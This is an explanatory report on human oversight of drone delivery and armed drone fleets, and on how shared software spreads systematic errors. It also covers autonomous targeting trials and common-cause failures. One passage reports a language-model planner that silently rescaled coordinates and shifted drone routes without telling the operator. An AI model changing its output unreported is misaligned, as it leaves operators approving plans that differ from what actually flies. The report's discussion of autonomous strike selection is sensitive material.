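# Human oversight of connected drone fleets and the detection of systematic errors

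## What a connected drone fleet is and what the human check does

A connected drone fleet is a group of unmanned aircraft that share software, data links or a control centre, so that what affects one aircraft can affect all of them. The clearest civil examples are in parcel delivery. Zipline, a US delivery company, wants the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, to approve up to 130,000 drone deliveries a day across Phoenix and Tucson, as Walsh (2026) reported in *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona*. One pilot per aircraft makes little commercial sense at that scale, so one person, the operator, supervises many drones at once, and software shared by the whole fleet makes decisions that pilots used to make. The firm or military unit that runs the drones is the operating organisation. Armed forces are interested for similar reasons.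 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has demonstrated a single mission commander supervising several cooperating aircraft, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical operations.

All of this works well as long as the software is right. But a software error can affect every aircraft in the fleet, and the operator may be the last person able to intervene.

### One delivery, from order to landing

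A fleet consists of the aircraft, the onboard software in each one, the radio link to the ground, the operators' control centre, and the planning software and maps that all the aircraft share. An ordinary delivery uses all of these.

Wing, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, has described such a delivery in detail because its planned expansion to Atlanta needed an environmental review. Wing wrote the FAA's *Draft Environmental Assessment for Wing Aviation, LLC Proposed Drone Package Delivery Operations* (2026) under the regulator's supervision, and the figures in it are upper limits for a proposed service. Wing wants up to 43 launch sites, which it calls nests, mostly in shopping-centre car parks. Each would hold up to 24 aircraft and make up to 400 deliveries a day, so the full service would have about 1,000 aircraft and make 17,200 deliveries a day.

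Each aircraft starts the day by hovering at about six feet for about a minute to test its systems, and it gets no deliveries until it has completed the day's checks. Up to seven times a week at each nest, an aircraft also hovers at about 60 feet to update the nest's reference map, which the other aircraft there presumably use too.

When a customer orders something, the planning software picks an aircraft, plans a route that stays clear of other flights, and finalizes it before takeoff. The same software, which Wing updates monthly, can route flights around schools and daycare centres depending on the time of day. The aircraft rises to 23 feet, hovers for 30 seconds to pick up the package, then climbs to between 150 and 300 feet and cruises at 59 miles per hour. Over the customer's yard it descends to 23 feet, lowers the package on a line, climbs again, flies back and lands on its assigned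 pad. Onboard software checks the aircraft's health throughout. If the flight cannot go as planned, the drone can turn back or make a slow controlled landing. Wing's *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver* says the drone aims for trees or fields, where people and traffic are less likely.

On most flights, the operator never needs to intervene. Blanks described the job in *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery*, when the company opened its first control centres, in Palo Alto and near Dallas. An operator there may be handling flights in Virginia or Texas. Operators have no joystick and no live camera picture. They monitor the missions, the weather, other air traffic and the general health of the system, and respond to alerts. If a drone needs moving on its charging pad, they send someone who works locally.

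That is a company's account of its own product, but the regulator's paperwork is similar. An FAA *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) lets one Wing operator run up to 100 drones, on condition that visual observers watch the surrounding airspace and that flights beyond the operator's line of sight carry no paid deliveries. The control station must show each aircraft's position, altitude, direction, speed, battery condition, link strength and navigation signal. It must also raise an alert when performance degrades, when the link drops, or when an aircraft leaves its geofence, the boundary that the software enforces. The aircraft itself measures and reports nearly everything on that list. The operator's commands travel over the same kind of radio link, and if it fails, the drone follows a procedure written in advance.

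### Ratios, supervision and the loop

The operator ratio is the number of people supervising to the number of aircraft they supervise. Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems (UAS)* (2025) gives the usual notation: 1:1 is one operator with one vehicle, 1:N is one operator with several, and m:N is several operators, possibly in different roles, sharing many vehicles. An airliner with two pilots is 2:1. NASA also uses "m:N" for a single pilot with many aircraft.

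US rules for small drones limit each pilot to one aircraft at a time (1:1) unless the operator gets a waiver. Wing has received approvals well beyond that ratio. The FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* records that Wing was flying deliveries at 1:2 in Christiansburg, Virginia, when the regulator considered allowing 1:8. An FAA *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) allowed 1:50 from May to August 2025, but only in areas closed to outsiders, and the 1:100 waiver took effect that September. These permissions cover different kinds of flying, so they don't form a clean trend for deliveries. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025) counted five US companies certified for multi-aircraft package delivery by November 2024.

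The ratio is a fairly crude measure of the operator's job. A NASA working group on these operations has suggested that workload depends on how many situations need a human rather than on the number of aircraft. Commercial UAV News reported in February 2026 that the group had changed its name and no longer focused only on the ratio.

At these ratios, the operator exercises supervisory control, which means setting goals and stepping in when needed while software flies the drones. *Personnel Selection, Roles, and Training for sUAS* (Sadler, Scheff and Chandarana, 2024), a briefing for the same working group, describes the pilot becoming a "system supervisor" whose main skills are managing automation and making decisions from system data and alerts. At a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Transition Planning from Old to New Ground-Control Systems* (2018), Nadine Sarter, a human-factors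 researcher at the University of Michigan, warned against treating this as a small adjustment. She argued that going from one drone to several changes the demands on attention, working memory and decision-making.

People in the field also talk about where the human stands relative to "the loop" of decisions. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, define the first two positions roughly as follows, and the third comes from Mitchell Bannink, chief remote pilot at the University of Adelaide, whom Marchbank interviewed for *The unseen hand*:

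- In the loop: the person makes the plans and approves the actions, and the system carries them out.
- On the loop: the system makes and carries out its own decisions, while the person supervises and can intervene.
- Out of the loop: the drone completes the operation without human intervention and reports back afterwards.

Being in the loop fits management by consent, where software proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. Being on the loop fits management by exception, where software acts unless a person objects in time. Wing's control centre is an example of on-the-loop oversight. When Bannink spoke to Marchbank, he thought most civil drone work still had a person in the loop.

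These labels describe who has the authority to decide, but not whether that person could tell a good decision from a bad one. An operator who has an override button but no evidence of a particular fault is out of the loop for that fault.

### Random and systematic errors

A random error starts in one aircraft. If a drone's motor wears out, that drone loses thrust, but the motors on the other drones are unaffected. Sadler and colleagues give a similar case in an invented scenario, where five operators each run ten drones over a fire zone in California. Five minutes in, one drone develops a battery problem. Its operator cancels that drone's mission, brings it home early and divides its work among the other nine, which can take it on because they have no fault.

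A systematic error recurs whenever the same conditions arise, because its cause lies in shared software, data, design or procedure. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang worked with a research system for search missions whose drones carry a vision model that recognises mist, snow and rain. A drone that detects rain flies lower and slower so that it can still pick out people on the ground. If the model mistook fine rain for clear air, every drone carrying it would fly too high and too fast to pick out people reliably whenever fine rain fell. Replacing one drone with another would not help, because the replacement would carry the same model. This example is hypothetical, but there have since been real cases in which several Amazon delivery drones made the same error as one another.

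The error repeats because an automated system performs a task the same way each time, even when that way is wrong. Engineers usually want this consistency. At the same workshop, John-Paul Clarke, a member of its steering committee, pointed out that if he designs a vehicle's control system and knows the vehicle's exact state and surroundings, he can predict what it will do. Another chapter of the proceedings, the National Academies' *The Reality of Full Ground-Control Automation* (2018), describes it as a strength of automation that it repeats a task in precisely the same way without getting worse at it.

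A systematic error may appear only under certain conditions. The rain fault could go unnoticed through a dry summer, and every test flight in that period would pass. Whether an error is random or systematic depends on its cause. A worn motor is a random error if that one motor was used unusually hard. If the supplier shipped a bad batch, it is a systematic error triggered by wear, though the first drone to come down looks the same in both cases.

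Safety conditions written for single failures may miss systematic ones. Wing's 100-drone waiver requires that the failure of an individual system not interfere with any other drone. This limits how far a random fault can spread, but a fault that every drone already has can affect the whole fleet without spreading.

### What a human check has to do

A person checking a fleet has to notice that something is wrong, judge what it means, and stop it in time. This is close to the standard definition of situational awareness that Agrawal and Cleland-Huang use (perceiving the environment, understanding it, and projecting how it will develop), but a check also has to end in an action.

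Problems are harder to notice from the ground than from a cockpit. Alan Hobbs, a human-factors researcher at San Jose State University and NASA, told Marchbank that a remote pilot may not know the aircraft is flying through turbulence, heavy rain or hail, and cannot smell smoke. Sarter also lists engine noise and vibration among the lost cues. The pilot has to rely mostly on the data the drone sends, along with any other sources the control centre provides.

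The operator's main judgment is whether a failure affects one aircraft or the whole fleet. Other drones can take over the work after a random fault, but they should probably stop working if the fault is systematic. The operator may also have to assess evidence from several drones at once. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang showed 26 students recordings of simulated missions in which several drones reacted to events and explained themselves on screen, and 83% of the students could not understand or verify all the simultaneous events. The students saw an early design, which the researchers then changed, so the result is weak evidence about how trained operators would perform with a better display. It does show that putting an explanation on screen doesn't guarantee that people can use it.

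Stopping can mean overriding a decision, giving the drone a new plan, withdrawing a permission or taking control for a while. Each takes time, and sometimes there isn't enough. Marcie Langelier of the US Navy told the 2018 workshop that the Navy would put automatic collision avoidance aboard its Triton surveillance drone because, with the closing speeds and communication delays involved, the manoeuvre could not wait for someone on the ground.

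An accident that Marchbank recounts shows that noticing a failure is not enough. On 6 August 2021, a US Air Force Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, had been in the air for 14 hours when its ground workstation locked up. The drone was programmed to fly back to base after such a failure, but its pilot did not cut the link to it, and it arrived too high, missed the runway and flew into the ground. Air Force investigators concluded that the drone would have made a normal approach if the pilot had cut the link. A frozen workstation is hard to overlook. The problem seems to have been that cutting the link made sense only to someone who knew what the automation would do while the link was still up.

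### The independence condition

Even an attentive operator with plenty of time adds little protection if they depend on the same faulty information as the machine. The chance that an error gets past the check is

$$P(\text{uncaught error}) = P(\text{machine wrong}) \times P(\text{person misses it} \mid \text{machine wrong})$$

If, to use invented numbers, the software makes a bad decision on one flight in 1,000 and the operator misses one bad decision in ten, then one flight in 10,000 goes wrong uncaught. But the miss rate that matters here is the rate when the software is wrong, which can be far higher than the operator's ordinary miss rate. For example, if the operator's only evidence about rain is a weather icon that the drone's own vision model generates, the icon is wrong whenever the model is. The operator then misses nearly all the resulting bad decisions, so the check catches almost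 none of them instead of nine in ten.

So the check helps only to the extent that the person has information and reasoning that do not share the machine's fault. Wing's operators have a separate weather feed, which is almost entirely independent of an onboard camera. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's revised display is partly independent, because it shows the operator the video frames behind a drone's decision and the operator can interpret them differently. The operator can see that the "person" the drone is following is a ball, but if water on the lens has ruined the picture, the operator can't interpret it any better than the drone can. Wing's operators can't make this kind of check because Wing sends no live images to anyone.

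Independent reasoning is harder to guarantee than independent data. An operator with a working weather radar may still defer to the drone's reading, a tendency known as automation bias. The engineers who built the rain detector may also have told the operator that it never misses rain.

### Twenty drones and one operator

The calculations use the example of a delivery fleet of 20 identical drones, all running the same software version and maps, with one operator in a control centre. This fleet is slightly smaller than a full Wing nest. Its ratio of 20 drones per operator is well above the 8 that Wing sought in Virginia and well below the 100 in Wing's 2025 waiver.

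By a rough estimate, a delivery drone flying at Wing's cruising speed takes a little over 13 minutes to make a round trip to the edge of a six-mile service area, counting the two hovers but not the climbs and descents. If all 20 drones are in the air and the operator divides attention evenly among them, each flight gets about 40 seconds.

Suppose the operator used to approve every launch. Twenty flights into fine rain then needed twenty approvals, and each time the operator could check the weather radar and refuse. Once the software launches on its own, the same flights need no approval and continue until somebody interrupts them. This change could remove a great deal of protection if the operator checked independent evidence each time, but it could also remove very little. People get worse at detailed repetitive tasks over time, as participants heard at the 2018 workshop, and someone who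 approves hundreds of safe launches a day may have stopped checking long before the software took over.

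## How decisions pass from the operator to the software

An operating organisation can let software approve launches while a person still chooses the drop point, or the other way round. It is therefore more useful to ask who makes each decision in a drone's mission than how autonomous the drone is.

### Two missions, decision by decision

A delivery flight involves at least five decisions: which route to fly, whether to launch, how to avoid other traffic, where to land in an emergency, and where the package (or the aircraft) should touch the ground. The last decision matters more than it may seem. Yanko Design's *Wing’s Walmart drones are coming to Denver and Seattle* (2026) describes how an Amazon drone opened its hatch over a backyard in Richmond, Texas, and dropped a customer's cat food, light bulbs and shoe insoles into her pool and hot tub. Amazon called the event rare. Wing's delivery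 line is gentler, but the package will still land in the wrong place if the spot is badly chosen.

An attack involves about five decisions: where to search, what the objects found there are (identification), which of them to attack (target selection), whether the attack may go ahead (authorisation), and how to steer the last stretch to the target (terminal guidance). Identification and selection can fail separately. A drone might correctly recognise three vehicles as military and then select the one parked beside a clinic.

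Control ranges from a person flying the aircraft directly to the software deciding without giving anyone a chance to intervene. Management by consent and management by exception lie between these extremes.

| Decision | Direct piloting | Management by consent | Management by exception | Full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery: route | Operator plans it | Software proposes a route, operator approves | Software sets the route, operator can change it | Software |
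| Delivery: launch | Operator launches | Software asks to launch, operator approves | Software launches unless the operator stops it | Software |
| Delivery: avoidance | Operator steers clear | Software suggests a manoeuvre, operator accepts | Software manoeuvres, operator can override | Software |
| Delivery: emergency landing | Operator picks a site and lands | Software suggests a site, operator approves | Software heads for a site, operator can redirect | Software |
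| Delivery: touchdown | Operator picks the spot | Software marks a spot, operator confirms | Software uses its spot unless the operator objects | Software |
| Attack: search | Operator flies and watches the video | Software proposes a search pattern, operator approves | Software searches, operator can redirect | Software, inside an area people set beforehand |
| Attack: identification | Operator recognises the object | Software suggests a label, operator confirms | Software's label stands unless the operator corrects it | Software |
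| Attack: target selection | Operator chooses | Software ranks targets, operator approves one | Software selects, operator can veto | Software |
| Attack: authorisation | Operator or commander orders the strike | Software requests permission, a person grants it | Strike proceeds unless a person aborts in time | No separate step after the mission starts |
| Attack: terminal guidance | Operator steers to impact | Operator releases the drone, software steers | Software steers, operator can break off | Software |

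Management by consent and management by exception differ most when the operator does nothing, because the drone then acts only under management by exception. Operators may fail to answer because they are busy or unsure, or because jamming has cut the link. In any of these cases, management by exception amounts to full delegation. A very short window for objecting has much the same effect, because an operator with two seconds to object to a strike can do little more than guess.

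Real missions combine arrangements from different columns. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review profile, describes the job of Trevor Wischnewsky, a pilot near Dallas for the delivery company Flytrex. He doesn't fly the drones, but he once brought one back when the wind picked up seconds after takeoff, which is management by exception. Keeping Flytrex's drones apart from competitors' drones is closer to full delegation, because the companies' systems share coordinates in real time and separate the flights automatically. In a press release carried by sUAS News, *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026), Flytrex says that nearly 10,000 of its flights overlap with other operators' flights each month.

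A single approval can also come to cover more decisions. When Wing opened its control centres, a pilot started each day by running the drones through a series of checks, and people then stepped back as orders came in, according to DroneDJ's *Wing offers a peek of its drone delivery remote command centers* (2022). In effect, the pilot approved a day's flying instead of each launch. An organisation can therefore keep requiring human approval for every flight or strike while each approval involves less and less checking.

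### The case for delegating

Even the smallest armed drone can take up to six people to control and maintain unless it follows a pre-programmed path, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a reprint from The Economist. An army short of soldiers would like one person to run several drones. Software that flies the drones reduces the number of pilots needed, but people still have to charge each drone's battery and attach its explosives.

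Management by consent also uses up much of the time that automation should save. In the example fleet of 20 delivery drones, a round trip takes a little over 13 minutes. If all 20 were in the air and the software asked for approval of the route, launch and drop point on every flight, the operator would get a request about every 13 seconds for the whole shift. At that rate, the operator would have to approve without looking or the company would have to hire more operators, so a company that wants neither will tend to move to management by exception.

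In war, jamming is probably the best reason to delegate decisions to software. A pilot who steers by live video loses control when the enemy jams the link. Chip.pl, a Polish technology site, reported that drones running software from Auterion, a US company, continue their assigned task after losing all contact with the operator. Auterion claims that its onboard vision modules can make up for lost GPS and track moving targets up to a kilometre away, according to Soha's *Một người Mỹ điều khiển 3 UAV tấn công cùng lúc*, a Vietnamese report on the company's press release.

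The risk of losing the link is a good argument for delegating terminal guidance and a weaker one for delegating target selection. A person can choose the target while the link still works and leave the last stretch to software. Software needs to choose the target only if the link fails before anyone has seen the candidates. Continuing without a link also means that nobody can call the drone off. Fink and Westlake (2026), who develop these systems and support their wider use, warn in *NATO Drones* that once communications begin to fail, there may be little opportunity to correct weak intelligence.

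Delivery companies have a milder version of the same problem. According to KIRO 7's *Drone delivery sees AI take to the skies* (2026), Bobby Healy, the founder of the Irish delivery company Manna, told The Infinite Loop, a publication from the technology company Nebius, that nothing related to safety should depend on a network because "networks can never be reliable". That justifies putting avoidance and emergency landing on the aircraft, but not continuing a delivery after the link is lost, since the drone can go home or land.

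Some decisions must be made faster than others. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), a Swedish developer's account of its own targeting software, describes a drone that flies at roughly 20 metres per second and processes each camera image in about 30 milliseconds, during which it travels 60 centimetres. If a person took one second to react, the drone would travel 20 metres, even without any delay on the radio link. An operator on the ground therefore cannot steer the last few metres as precisely as onboard software can, at least against a moving target. Choosing a target usually allows more time. In a Swedish test in January 2026, the drone spent about 200 seconds on reconnaissance, and a person with a working link could have looked at a picture of the proposed target in a fraction of that time.

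The hardest cases involve many targets arriving at once. A soldier in Ukraine's National Guard with the call sign Samosud told The Economist that a system for running several drones together had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast for individual drones to stop. This is one user's judgment, but it seems right, because the number of pilots limits the response to such assaults, and approving each target faster wouldn't remove that limit.

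The last argument is that software makes fewer mistakes than pilots. This may well be true for routine flying. The Global Hawk that crashed in 2021 would have made a normal approach if its pilot had cut the link and let the automation fly it back to base. A fair test would compare how often pilots and software make mistakes on the same missions, but developers tend to publicise other numbers. Auterion counts strikes, Swarmer (a Ukrainian software firm) counts missions, and Scaleout gives the accuracy of its position estimates. Even if software made fewer errors on average, it could still make systematic errors, which twenty separate pilots are unlikely to share.

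### Delivery and police fleets in 2026

Delivery companies have delegated nearly everything in the first half of the table to software. Blanks, Wing's head of flight operations, wrote that individual flights don't require human interaction. Wing says it makes thousands of home deliveries a day, and by November 2026 it was flying Walmart orders in six US areas, according to DroneXL's *Wing* (2026). Yanko Design cites filings that would allow 147,200 flights a day across 368 launch sites, far more than Wing flies now.

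The reported number of drones per operator varies widely, as does the strength of the evidence. Wischnewsky watches up to 10 Flytrex drones at his busiest. Sacra's *BVLOS Enables Scalable Drone Delivery*, a secondary summary, reports that Manna describes one remote operator supervising up to 20. JLW Newsletter's *Logistics & Drone Delivery* reports that Australia's aviation regulator has authorised Wing to fly 50 drones per pilot in Logan City, which is weaker evidence than the regulator's own notice would be. These figures are all maximums, so they are little guide to how many drones an operator watches in an ordinary hour or could watch well. In the US, deliveries beyond the pilot's sight also require an air carrier certificate and an exemption or waiver, according to the FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)*.

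Some approvals remove people whose evidence doesn't come from the drones. The FAA gave Zipline permission to fly without visual observers (Daleo, *Zipline drone delivery secures latest BVLOS approval in wave of FAA exemptions*). Observers are expensive and can't cover a large area, but they watch the sky directly, so a fault in a drone's sensors doesn't affect what they see. Without them, the remote operator depends more on data from the machines.

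Police drone operations have fewer drones per pilot and leave more decisions to the pilot. Skydio's *The BVLOS revolution continues*, a manufacturer's sponsored article, says the FAA allowed one Las Vegas police pilot to oversee up to four drones in September 2025. The New York Power Authority got a similar approval in January 2026, and 12 more public safety agencies followed. In one use Skydio describes, a drone over an emergency runs low on battery and the pilot summons a second one to relieve it. Software flies both drones between the base and the scene while the pilot concentrates on the emergency. The software handles the route and landing, but a person still decides what the camera should look at.

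### Armed drones in combat

In the best-documented combat systems in Ukraine, a person selects the targets. Pasika, from the Lviv company Sine Engineering, handles a drone's communications, navigation and route planning. The drones fly themselves to a predefined area and circle there, in radio contact with one another. The operator identifies the targets, chooses which to strike and gives the order.

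Swarmer's system delegates a bit more. In its first reported success, in September 2025, one operator controlled a scout drone and two bombers. The operator used the scout to find a target, and the bombers engaged it automatically. According to The Straits Times, the company says it has since tested swarms of up to 25 drones. Fink and Westlake report that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. This is a developers' count, and it doesn't separate missions with several coordinated drones from single-drone missions. In the arrangement Fink and Westlake describe, the operator confirms the target and decides whether to engage.

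Auterion's boss, Lorenz Meier, told Bloomberg that drones with Auterion technology had carried out 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, and that several hundred strikes had used automatic target recognition, in which AI helps identify the target. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian version of the article, adds that a representative of Ukraine's armed forces could not comment. Meier also said that a human commander always checks the target the AI has found and selected before letting the drone strike, but that the technology could already do the whole process without one. The Economist suggested earlier in the year that Auterion's swarming software might already be in use in Ukraine, but by August Bloomberg was reporting that the company's drones there operated autonomously and individually.

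Russia may have gone further. On 6 July 2026 a small winged Russian drone hit a wall while trying to reach a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage from this and other attacks and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which relays New York Times reporting. The claim comes from one side in the war. Investigators can learn from wreckage what software a drone carried, but it is harder to tell whether an operator approved this particular target.

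Large mature swarms don't seem to have reached the front yet. Some Ukrainian analysts told The Economist that swarms of tens of drones were two or three years away, mainly because the radio networks that let drones share data are hard to scale.

### Trials and demonstrations

Auterion's demonstration on a Maryland farm shows where an operator can hand control to the software. Five small quadcopters took off together and flew in a V formation toward a Cold War tank. The operator identified the tank in the picture from the lead drone's camera, zoomed in and selected five patches of pixels on it, one for each drone. He then flipped up a red safety cover and pressed a button to authorise the attack. From then on, the drones steered themselves. Each one locked onto its patch and would have followed it if the tank had moved. They crossed the last 200 metres and hit the tank's side one after another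 with chalk charges.

Auterion had already tested this with live explosives at Camp Blanding, a military base in Florida. One operator sent three drones against three inflatable tanks, and the drones destroyed them all. The Pentagon published video of the test in January 2026 as part of Swarm Forge, its competition to develop drone swarms. According to Auterion, the operator designated the targets and authorised the attack, while the software handled navigation, coordination and guidance to impact. The test shows that one person can start three coordinated strikes, but because it used inflatable tanks on a test range, it provides little evidence of how well the system would distinguish targets in a populated area.

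A Swarm Forge trial in June 2026 tested whether drones could tell military vehicles from civilian ones in a realistic setting, with mixed results. Some drones proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the designated operating area, but human commanders rejected the targets. A defence official told Bloomberg that the drones had probably fallen back on earlier training to recognise white Toyota Hiluxes in a desert.

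This is good evidence that management by consent works, at least when the error is visible. The commanders could apparently recognise a civilian pickup, and its position outside the operating area gave them another reason to refuse. They may also have been alert, as people in a trial usually are. The official called the arrangement "over the loop", meaning that the drones can find and attack a target autonomously but a human commander confirms the choice. In the table, this counts as delegated search and identification followed by consent at the point of selection.

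In the Swedish test of January 2026, software selected the target. A drone from BAE Systems Bofors, running software by the startup Scaleout, detected and located possible targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reported that someone pressed a button to start the system, that a pilot stood by as a failsafe, and that the mission took under 320 seconds and did not need communications.

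People set the mission's parameters so that the drone would attack an armoured engineering vehicle, and the software identified which object in front of it was such a vehicle. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, stresses that the drone relied on a human-drawn map. Saying that the drone "chose its own target" is therefore accurate but gives it somewhat too much credit.

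Scaleout has described how this kind of selection works in a demonstration flown at −18 °C, which Tom's Hardware treats as a separate event. The onboard model labels each object in the camera image and gives a confidence value. The software estimates the object's distance from its apparent size and its known real size, then averages repeated sightings, giving more weight to those with higher confidence values. A formula scores every object found so far, and the drone goes after the one with the highest score. If it loses sight of the target, it flies to the last known position and looks again.

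The target ranking keeps updating in flight. Scaleout presents the drone's ability to switch to a higher-priority target without any action by the operator as an advantage. This complicates oversight, because a person's approval of an attack on one vehicle presumably shouldn't carry over to another. A system that re-ranks its targets therefore needs to either stay locked on the approved target or request approval again before switching.

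### Announced systems and state-media claims

The Pentagon is also developing the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software intended to let a single operator command a mixed group of unmanned vehicles in the air and other domains. Sputnik's *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026), a Russian state-media report that quotes a Pentagon statement, says the project began in January 2026 and that results will follow when the programme ends. The software's performance cannot be assessed yet, so the report is evidence only of what the Pentagon wants.

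In March, China's state broadcaster CCTV showed a system called Atlas, in which one command vehicle can reportedly manage 96 drones from two launch vehicles. In the footage, Atlas picked out a command vehicle among three similar-looking targets, launched drones and hit it. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* notes that everything known about Atlas comes from Chinese state media and affiliated experts, and that nobody has verified it independently. Even if the number is right, it doesn't show whether one person chooses the target for all 96 drones or the drones choose for themselves.

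### Mission orders in ordinary language

In all these systems, people still have to mark targets, set areas or configure priorities. Some researchers want operators to simply describe the mission instead. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns one sentence, such as a request to check some houses because one might be on fire, into routes for up to five drones.

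It works in several steps:

1. A language model at the ground station reads the sentence and works out what kinds of places to inspect.
2. A vision-language model, which can interpret pictures as well as text, marks up to 15 points on an archival aerial map. A building gets one point and a lake or forest gets an even spread.
3. The system shows the points to the operator.
4. An ordinary, fixed program divides the points among the drones so that the longest route is as short as possible.
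5. A small model then checks the camera image every 16 metres along each route and reports any image in which the probability of, say, flames or smoke is above a threshold.

In 255 simulated missions with three different language models, the drones located the incident 244 times (95.7%). The flight time in seconds with $N$ drones was roughly

$$T(N) = 332 + \frac{174}{N}$$

The first term is large because every drone has to fly to the area and back however the work is divided, so no number of drones would make the flight more than about 1.5 times faster. Adding a second drone achieves half of the possible saving. The operator gives one sentence of input regardless of the number of drones.

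A typical mission returned 37 images for the operator to check, and in the wildfire missions typically only 57% of the reported images showed the fire. If a wildfire mission returned 37 images, about 16 would be false alarms. Failures were harder to spot than false alarms. In 5 of the 11 failed missions, the planner put no point near the incident, so no drone went there. In the other 6, a drone flew over the incident but the onboard model didn't report it. An operator might catch the planning failures by studying the map before launch, but in the other 6 missions would have no image of the incident to check.

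In one prototype, the language model wrote the program for dividing up the routes. One model rescaled the coordinates without reporting it, which shifted every drone's route. If this happened after the map appeared on screen, the drones would have flown to different points from the ones the operator had approved. Sautenkov and colleagues dealt with this by moving the calculation from the language model to fixed code. That seems like the right approach, though it protects only the steps that someone has thought to put in fixed code.

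The study had no human participants, so it does not show whether operators would notice a missing point or a false alarm. Sautenkov and colleagues call their statements about operators hypotheses. The simulation left out wind, batteries and obstacles, the incidents were artificial images pasted onto maps, and the researchers tuned the detection thresholds on the same maps they used for testing. The 95.7% result is therefore likely to be too high for real flights.

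### What drops out of the operator's view

When software plans a delivery route, the operator sees the chosen route but usually not the ones it rejected. If the shared map lacks a new crane, the route still looks safe to the operator, whose screen uses the same map. Automatic launch removes the operator's chance to check the weather before each flight. With automatic avoidance, the operator may learn of a manoeuvre only once it is under way. In an emergency landing, the operator no longer chooses where the drone comes down, and at Wing has no live picture to show whether anyone is standing there. If a drone is about to touch down in a pool, its position data show the operator only that it has reached its assigned point.

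In an attack, the operator first loses information when software takes over the search. A pilot who flies the drone sees the whole scene, while a supervisor sees only what the software reports and can't tell from the screen whether it missed a vehicle. With automatic identification, the operator gets a label and perhaps an image, as the commanders did with the pickups. With automatic selection, the operator doesn't see the lower-ranked candidates unless the display includes them, or know the reasons for the ranking unless someone explains the formula.

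Authorisation is often the last decision left to a person, and it depends on what the software has already filtered. Terminal guidance then carries out that decision while the situation can still change. In the Maryland demonstration, the operator made the last choice with 200 metres to go. If a crew had climbed out of the tank to surrender after that, the drones would have kept following the patches of pixels they were tracking unless the operator was still watching, had a link and could call them off.

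## How a single fault reaches every aircraft

When one program makes the decisions that twenty pilots used to make, a single fault in it can cause the same error in all twenty aircraft. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, which the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, defines as several components failing from a shared root cause. The nuclear industry has published guidelines on such failures since 1975 because they can defeat redundancy, as Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. A spare pump, for example, is little help if whatever stopped the first pump also stops it.

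A common-cause failure needs a cause and a coupling that lets the cause affect more than one component. In the hypothetical rain fault, the cause is fine rain and the coupling is the vision model that every drone uses. Drones with different vision models could fly through the same rain and make different mistakes or none.

### Routes by which a fault spreads

A software update is the most direct way for a fault to reach every aircraft, because its purpose is to make them all behave the same way. Wing updates its planning software monthly, and some armed forces seem to update theirs more often. According to iHLS, a security trade site, Russia makes weekly updates to the targeting software of the V2U, an attack drone that finds its own targets, and tests 20 to 50 of the drones a day. If that is right, each version gets at most about 350 tests. A fault that appears on one flight in 1,000 has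 about a 70% chance of not appearing in 350 test flights.

Drones that share a perception model misread the same scenes, so a second look from the same model adds little. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six vision-language models on a path-following task whose answer is a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave exactly the same wrong sequence between 42% and 74% of the time, depending on the model. With so many possible sequences, this would almost never happen by chance. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) found that when a model was wrong about objects in an image, a second call to the same model rarely disagreed with the first, and a different model gave a better warning. Both papers tested general-purpose models on still images, so the percentages don't carry over to a drone's detector, and two drones also see a scene from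 slightly different angles. Still, if one drone confirms what another has seen and both run the same model, an operator should probably count that as little more than one sighting.

Extra sensors help less if the same software handles all of them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a paper on road vehicles, notes that programs for combining camera, lidar and radar data are often designed on the assumption that the sensors degrade independently. That assumption fails when a software fault freezes or delays the data before the program combines them.

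Wrong maps and planning assumptions can pass checks that look independent. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a data pipeline that compares two public catalogues of satellites. Two implementations correctly followed the same wrong reading of the data, so their results agreed perfectly and the check raised no alarm. A delivery company could make the same kind of mistake if its map gave obstacle heights in metres but both the route planner and the program that checks routes read them as feet. Both programs would treat a 60-metre crane as 60 feet tall and approve a route that runs into it at 150 feet.

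Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, gives an example of a hidden assumption in crewed aircraft. Eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Everyone knew that the date line existed, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there. All eight aircraft carried the same software and crossed the same line, so flying in a group provided no redundancy.

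Drones with faultless software can still go wrong together if they depend on the same outside signal. An attacker who transmits false GPS signals can make a drone miscalculate its position, and one transmitter can affect every drone in range that relies on GPS. Sheh, Geappen and Harriss, in *Autonomous Cybersecurity and AI Risk Management for Uncrewed Systems*, give an example from 2020, when an artist pulled 99 phones across a bridge in a wagon and Google Maps reported a traffic jam. Any autonomous vehicle that took its traffic data from Google Maps would have received the same false report. They also point out that an outage in a cloud route planner would affect every vehicle that relies on it.

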